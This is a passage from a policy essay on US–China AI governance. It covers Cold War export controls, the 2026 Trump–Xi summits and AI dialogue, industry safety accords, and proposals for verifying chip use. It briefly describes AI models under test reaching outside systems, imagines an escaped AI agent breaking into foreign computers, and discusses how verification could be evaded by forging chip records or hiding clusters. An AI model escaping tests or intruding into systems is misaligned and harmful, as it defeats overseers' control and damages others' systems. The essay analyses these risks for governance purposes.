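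The strongest evidence that the embargo had an effect comes from computing. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, and their factories began producing the copies in the early 1970s. Western estimates in the 1980s often put Soviet microelectronics five to ten years behind. It is unclear how much of that lag the embargo caused, since central planning gave factories little reason to innovate, and a country that copies a machine is bound to be behind its designer. Researchers have the same difficulty estimating what China would have achieved without chip controls.

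The embargo never fully stopped Western technology from reaching the Soviet Union. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, began giving French intelligence thousands of documents on a Soviet programme that obtained this technology through spies and front companies. In the same decade Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg supplied machine tools and controllers to a Leningrad shipyard, which used them to cut submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model. American officials said the propellers made Soviet submarines much harder to hear, although the submarines had started getting quieter before the tools arrived.

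At first, CoCom's members cooperated partly because Washington could threaten to cut off aid to those that didn't. As America's allies recovered from the war, they gave in to its pressure less often. In 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions that members had placed on China, and others followed. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan backed down within five months. BIS's foreign direct product rule also restricts foreign-made goods based on American technology, but it has more force because chip plants depend on American machines.

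CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives members no veto over each other's sales and includes Russia, so the United States has had to negotiate separately with the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking machines.

The superpowers still reached arms control agreements while CoCom was in force, including a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, limits on missiles and missile defences in 1972, and a treaty abolishing a class of missiles in 1987. Offering trade as a reward was less successful. The two countries signed a trade agreement in 1972, but Congress then made normal trading terms depend on freer emigration from the Soviet Union, and Moscow cancelled the agreement in January 1975.

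The record of the treaties is encouraging for supporters of chip controls, but the comparison is somewhat too favorable to them. By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other, and an embargo on computers did not change that. The chip controls restrict the main input to the technology that the United States and China would be negotiating about, so Beijing has more reason to see them as an attempt to decide the outcome in advance.

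### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. After their first meeting, in Beijing, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collected the views of specialists, who saw an "uncertain promise" in the new channels for consultation. AI then came up in the trade talks to prepare for the second meeting, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

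Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Yet CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House had said the two leaders agreed on the term "super intelligence".

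Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from a company's tests in one country and broke into computers in the other, the victim might mistake it for a government attack. A quick explanation would help, but only if someone answered the call. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, although *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit.

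Neither side had to slow any AI project or show the other anything. Technology restrictions, the harder subject, also stayed unresolved. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) lists them among the questions the leaders left to later negotiations when they extended their trade truce by two months.

### Shenzhen, three days after the new chip rule

Relations over AI worsened before the leaders met again. In October Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's commerce ministry voiced "resolute opposition", as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported. Even so, by 11 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, was saying that the two countries' AI dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

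On 16 November the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries responded the next day. The foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said they departed from the consensus the two leaders had reached and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

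Trump and Xi still met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition, which they would need before they could limit it.

Bessent described a more specific understanding the following day. He told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans to be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and then that no "major" military operation should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version would leave smaller operations to machines. Either version would go further than President Biden's November 2024 understanding with Xi, which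 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the understanding Bessent described limits how armed forces use AI, not how fast companies develop it, and it is very hard for either country to check that the other is keeping a human involved.

The leaders disagreed in public about anything broader. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) adds that Trump thought regulation could hamper innovation, and that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Xi did not offer to slow Chinese development, although his position sounds more cautious than Trump's. Two months earlier, his foreign ministry had dismissed a slowdown as fearmongering.

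Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts expect the new chip restrictions to test the improved relations between the two countries (CNA, 2026, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

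Governments have also made agreements with AI companies. On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

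1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

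The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord followed several incidents in which models under test reached outside systems, including four that Anthropic reported. It creates no legal duties, though it allows that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms as pressing ahead and self-policing, and reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start".

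All the leading American developers accepted the same terms under the accord, which in principle eases the fear that a careful company will lose to a careless American rival. But the auditors only have to assess whether a company's controls work, so two companies can both comply while one takes much larger risks. The accord sets no waiting period and no level of danger at which a company must stop. It also does little to reassure Beijing, because the auditors report to a company's own board.

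Six governments, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most to a race, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

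### Chips as a reward and as a grievance

Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, proposed in 2025 that governments turn the chip controls into a Secure Chips Agreement. He modelled it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections can obtain civilian nuclear technology. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency certified that it regulated frontier AI to a common standard. Unlike the present controls, the agreement would make access to chips depend on how carefully a country's developers work.

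Offering chips in return for restraint can attract Beijing only if China wants the chips and cannot get them otherwise. Smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's computing power, so anyone who hopes to make this trade should want strict enforcement first. China's own policy is another obstacle. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence, because China is trying to build its own. He thinks China is many years behind. If he is right, China could come to want American chips more, but the offer will lose its value if Huawei catches up.

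Beijing would also have to believe that Washington would keep to a deal. In 2025 the US government blocked sales of the H20 chip to China and allowed them again within three months, and Congress could overturn a deal as it did in the 1970s. Washington has doubts about Beijing too. In late 2025 China promised to remove its export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). Ten months later American officials were still complaining that deliveries were too low.

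Washington has already used chips in bargaining, but not over AI safety. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the resumption of H20 sales to China to a deal over rare-earth magnets. Once Washington has traded a concession for magnets, it can no longer offer the same concession in return for inspections. It has never said what safety measures would persuade it to relax the controls.

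According to the opposing theory, Chinese resentment of the controls blocks agreement, because Beijing sees them as a sign that Washington wants a permanent lead and would see any request to inspect Chinese chips as a way of enforcing the embargo. China's behaviour gives this theory some support. At the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. Two months later Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan, so it does sometimes suspend one negotiation over a separate dispute.

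In November 2026, the toughest new export rule in years came out three days before a summit that China was hosting, but China kept the meeting, and Xi and Trump discussed AI safety. This is good evidence that tighter controls need not stop the two governments from talking. It is much weaker evidence that they could still reach an agreement with inspections, which would require far more of Beijing than a hotline or a statement of principle. China also wanted lower tariffs and a longer truce, so it had reasons unrelated to AI to keep the meeting.

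The two theories are compatible. The prospect of lifting a restriction can serve as a reward if the conditions for lifting it are stated, but a restriction with no end in sight only creates a grievance.

### Counting chips and checking what they do

An agreement to slow down would need a way to catch cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace each other only if neither can hide its progress for long. Chips are the most promising thing to inspect, partly because they are easy to number.

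Inspectors could start with production, since a few plants make nearly all advanced chips. A register could record each chip as it leaves the factory and each later sale, and inspectors could visit data centres to check serial numbers against it. Existing chips would be harder to track, because Beijing itself may not know where all the smuggled ones are. Even 290,000 H100s, the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten days if someone connected them in one cluster and ran them at 40% of their top speed.

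A large cluster would be hard to hide. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 110,000 American homes, and its power lines and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. Ten sites of 14 megawatts each would look much more like ordinary factories, though they would be harder to use for one training run.

Inspectors of declared data centres need to learn what the chips are doing without learning the owner's secrets. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a short fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of chips. If 5% of the chips at a site were working on a forbidden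 run, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

That calculation holds only if nobody can forge a chip's records, which is not yet safe to assume. Researchers with physical access to commercial processors have defeated similar security features, and a government would have years to try. Each country would also have to trust chips that the other designed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking the location of exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. American inspectors would presumably have the same suspicions about Huawei's chips.

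Another idea is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions requires much less communication between groups. A data centre with slow connections could therefore serve customers but could not easily train a frontier model. This distinction has become less clear since models began to do some of the research, because a data centre that only runs finished models can now contribute a lot to developing the next one.

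Any limit on training compute would also have to fall over time. If the compute needed for dangerous abilities fell as fast as the compute needed for the modest test score that Mertens and colleagues tracked, about fivefold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to 2 × 10²⁵ after a year and 4 × 10²⁴ after two. The two governments would have to agree on each reduction.

New hardware could replace the old fairly quickly. The total computing power of AI chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so if every chip sold from some date onward kept secure records, chips without them would provide only about 16% of the world's total two years later. But that 16% could still be a lot of computing power. If the date had been May 2026, when the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, the unmonitored chips would have around ten times the computing power China had at the end of 2025.
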